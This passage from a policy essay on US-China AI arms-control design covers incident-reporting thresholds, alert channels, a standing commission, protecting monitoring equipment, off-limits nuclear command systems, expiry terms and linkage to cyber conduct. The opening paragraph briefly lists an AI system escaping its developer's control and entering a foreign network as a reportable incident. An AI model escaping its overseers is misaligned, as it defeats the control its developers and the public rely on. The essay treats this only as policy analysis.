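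The two governments would probably find it easiest to agree on thresholds based on visible effects. They could list, for example, an AI system that has escaped its developer's control and entered a foreign network, or any AI-run intrusion that interrupts electricity, hospitals or payments. The Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian has proposed reporting deadlines and some consequence for failing to report, which goes further than anything Washington has published on reporting.

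No threshold will persuade a government to report its own covert operations, but a channel could let the victim ask the other side to stop without requiring anyone to confess. The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1989), published in the United Nations Treaty Series, contains such a rule. The top military officers of the United States and the Soviet Union signed it, and it took effect in 1990. Forces that detect harmful interference with their command networks may tell the other side's nearby forces that those forces appear to be causing it. If the other side finds that this is true, it must quickly stop, but it doesn't have to explain or apologise.

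That rule covers only forces operating near each other in peacetime, and only interference that could hurt people or damage equipment. It doesn't cover a hacker in an office in Nanjing or anyone who quietly copies files. The United States and China would need a version that covers remote intrusions.

A victim that used such a rule would still reveal that it had found the intruder, and perhaps how, as American negotiators feared when they complained about missile signals. Governments would therefore use it only for intrusions more dangerous than the loss of an intelligence source. An alert should also state how confident the sender is, because early accounts can be wrong. The US Justice Department took two days to correct its first statement on QTFY's victims.

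### A commission for complaints, and protection for monitors

Alerts deal with the first hours, but many disputes about hacking will last for months. A standing commission would give officials a private place to settle them, as the Standing Consultative Commission did for SALT and the annual naval reviews did for incidents at sea. The 1989 agreement also set up a Joint Military Commission, which was to meet at least once a year. Fortna's finding that joint commissions help peace last supports creating one.

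Any commission is vulnerable because a government can stop attending. In 2014 the US Congress restricted military cooperation with Russia because of Ukraine, and Moss counts this restriction among the obstacles to revising the 1972 agreement. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled the talks held under the 1998 maritime agreement after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Setting meeting dates in advance would help a little, because a government would then have to cancel publicly instead of quietly failing to agree on a date. Letting officials meet by video or in a third country could also help when a visit to the rival's capital would look bad.

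A future agreement that includes monitoring equipment would also need a ban on interfering with that equipment, modelled on the ABM Treaty's protection of satellites. The ban should probably cover altering or disabling the monitors but not reading their data. Neither side could detect or prove every instance of reading, so banning it would mostly produce accusations.

Tampering can be hard to trace, so a government that sabotaged a meter in its own data centre could blame foreign hackers. An agreement could require the host country to restore the equipment by a deadline, whoever damaged it. In Iran, inspectors waited six months to replace their cameras after the attack on Karaj. A two-week deadline, for example, with human inspectors monitoring the site in the meantime, would leave both a cheating host and an outside hacker with less to gain from disabling the equipment. A state might still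 blame repeated faults on bad luck, and at some point the other side would have to decide whether to believe it.

### Targets that both sides leave alone

Péczeli proposes that nuclear powers promise not to carry out any cyber operation against each other's nuclear forces or the systems that command them, because a state that found intruders there in a crisis might launch early.

The promise should cover spying as well as sabotage, because a defender usually can't tell which one an intruder intends. Giving up this spying would be a large concession. Each government badly wants to know whether the other is keeping its nuclear weapons under human control, as both committed to do in Lima, and spying is one of the few direct ways to check.

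Péczeli accepts that the promise would be hard to verify and would rely on the threat of a response in kind. But responding in kind would mean hacking the other side's nuclear command systems, which would recreate the danger the promise was meant to prevent. A penalty elsewhere, such as sanctions on the agency responsible, would be safer. In Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's war game, most teams that had a weapon against the enemy's nuclear command used it once war had started. An off-limits rule might therefore do more good in peacetime, by keeping intruders from gaining access.

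Deciding which systems to protect is also difficult, because armed forces sometimes use the same satellites and networks for nuclear and conventional orders, and neither side would disclose the layout of its nuclear command system. Biden's 2021 list of 16 sectors failed partly because it covered so much of the economy. A short list of functions, such as launch orders and early warning, would reveal less than a list of networks. Intruders could still enter a protected system by mistake, but a duty to leave when told would deal with some of those cases.

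### Expiry dates and milder penalties

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) on missile launchers was meant to last five years while Washington and Moscow negotiated something better, and its terms weren't supposed to prejudice the next agreement. A fixed term suits AI because the technology and the balance between the two countries could change a great deal in two or three years. It also lets an unhappy government wait for the agreement to expire instead of withdrawing.

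A fixed expiry date is dangerous because it may fall just after a scandal. New START was due to expire soon after the SolarWinds hack, but both governments already wanted to extend it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement reduces this risk by renewing automatically every three years unless one side gives six months' notice. An AI agreement could combine automatic renewal with a compulsory review of its technical thresholds, so that a dispute over one threshold wouldn't threaten the rest of the agreement.

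Governments also need penalties milder than withdrawal. In 1980, the American delegation attended the review but skipped the banquets, and American delegations kept to an austere style for several years. The table gives an illustrative set of graduated responses for an AI agreement, which neither government has proposed.

| Event | Response | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on an ordinary government network | Sanctions or indictments outside the agreement | Everything |
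| AI-run disruption of a civilian service, source unclear | An alert, then a special session of the commission | Everything |
| Damage to monitoring equipment | A deadline for repair and temporary extra inspections | All limits |
| Intrusion into a nuclear command system | A demand to stop, a call between leaders and suspension of benefits such as joint research | The incident channel and all promises of restraint |
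| Refusal to stop, or repeated tampering | Six months' notice of withdrawal | The incident channel, even after withdrawal |

In the opening example, handling nine out of ten would-be endings this way would account for the whole improvement from 3.5 years to 35. Nobody has measured how well such a scale would work, and it has two flaws. A rival that knows the penalty for each violation may decide that some violations are worth the penalty. Domestic anger can also push a president to a harsher response, as it pushed Colombia's president to suspend talks with the FARC. Keeping the details private would help with both problems but would make it harder to show the public that the government had responded.

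### Should AI talks depend on China's hacking?

*Before parity*, a China Books Review essay written shortly before the May 2026 Beijing summit, argues that the two governments should agree on some principles immediately, including restraint towards civilian infrastructure, but that deeper engagement should depend on measurable changes in China's cyber conduct. It argues that China's record of espionage and pre-positioning makes trust on AI safety hard to justify. The essay also suggests rewards for Chinese restraint, such as letting Anthropic's engineers use the company's Mythos model to test the software of some important Chinese companies.

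The 2015 US-China agreement on commercial hacking offers some support for making AI cooperation depend on restraint in cyber operations, because China accepted limits under threat of sanctions and hacked less for a while. Without any such link, a government could collect the benefits of AI cooperation while breaking into its partner's power grid.

Linkage has practical problems, though. It needs a measure of Chinese hacking that both sides accept, and existing counts vary enormously depending on what they include. It could also give outsiders a veto, since criminals using Artex could raise the count whatever Beijing did.

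The argument for insulation is that an incident channel is most useful just after a hack, when linkage would close it. Cifrino made essentially the same point in 1980. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a "habit of talking", and governments can't form one if they stop talking after every scandal. But insulation gives up some leverage, and opponents at home can easily describe it as rewarding an attacker.

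The two approaches conflict less if governments apply them to different things. Linkage makes sense for benefits that one side wants from the other, such as access to chips or joint testing, because withholding them mostly hurts the offender, whereas closing a crisis channel hurts both sides. *Before parity* comes close to this division, since it makes only deeper engagement conditional. But American officials kept chip controls out of the September talks, which removed the reward Beijing wanted most. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) predicted that new American chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal would test the détente.

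Official Chinese statements present AI as part of the wider relationship with the United States. According to the Global Times, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson described the September trade consultations, which included the AI dialogue, as guided by "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, and win-win cooperation", and said follow-up contact would continue through those consultations. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the state news agency's account of the Shenzhen meeting, describes Xi as trying to keep relations as a whole on course. If AI talks are a product of good relations, it is natural to suspend them when relations are bad.

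Beijing cancelled military talks with Washington in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. A clause that protected an AI agreement only from cyber incidents would therefore not cover one of the most likely causes of a breakdown.

Moving the incident channel out of the trade talks would remove one source of trouble. The planned memorandum on military crisis communications could include it, but the two militaries have often been the first to stop talking. A pair of technical agencies might do better if their staff could quickly get a warning to the leaders. The Soviet navy protected the 1972 agreement partly because it enjoyed having an American counterpart, so it would help to choose Chinese officials who would also gain standing in Beijing from the job.
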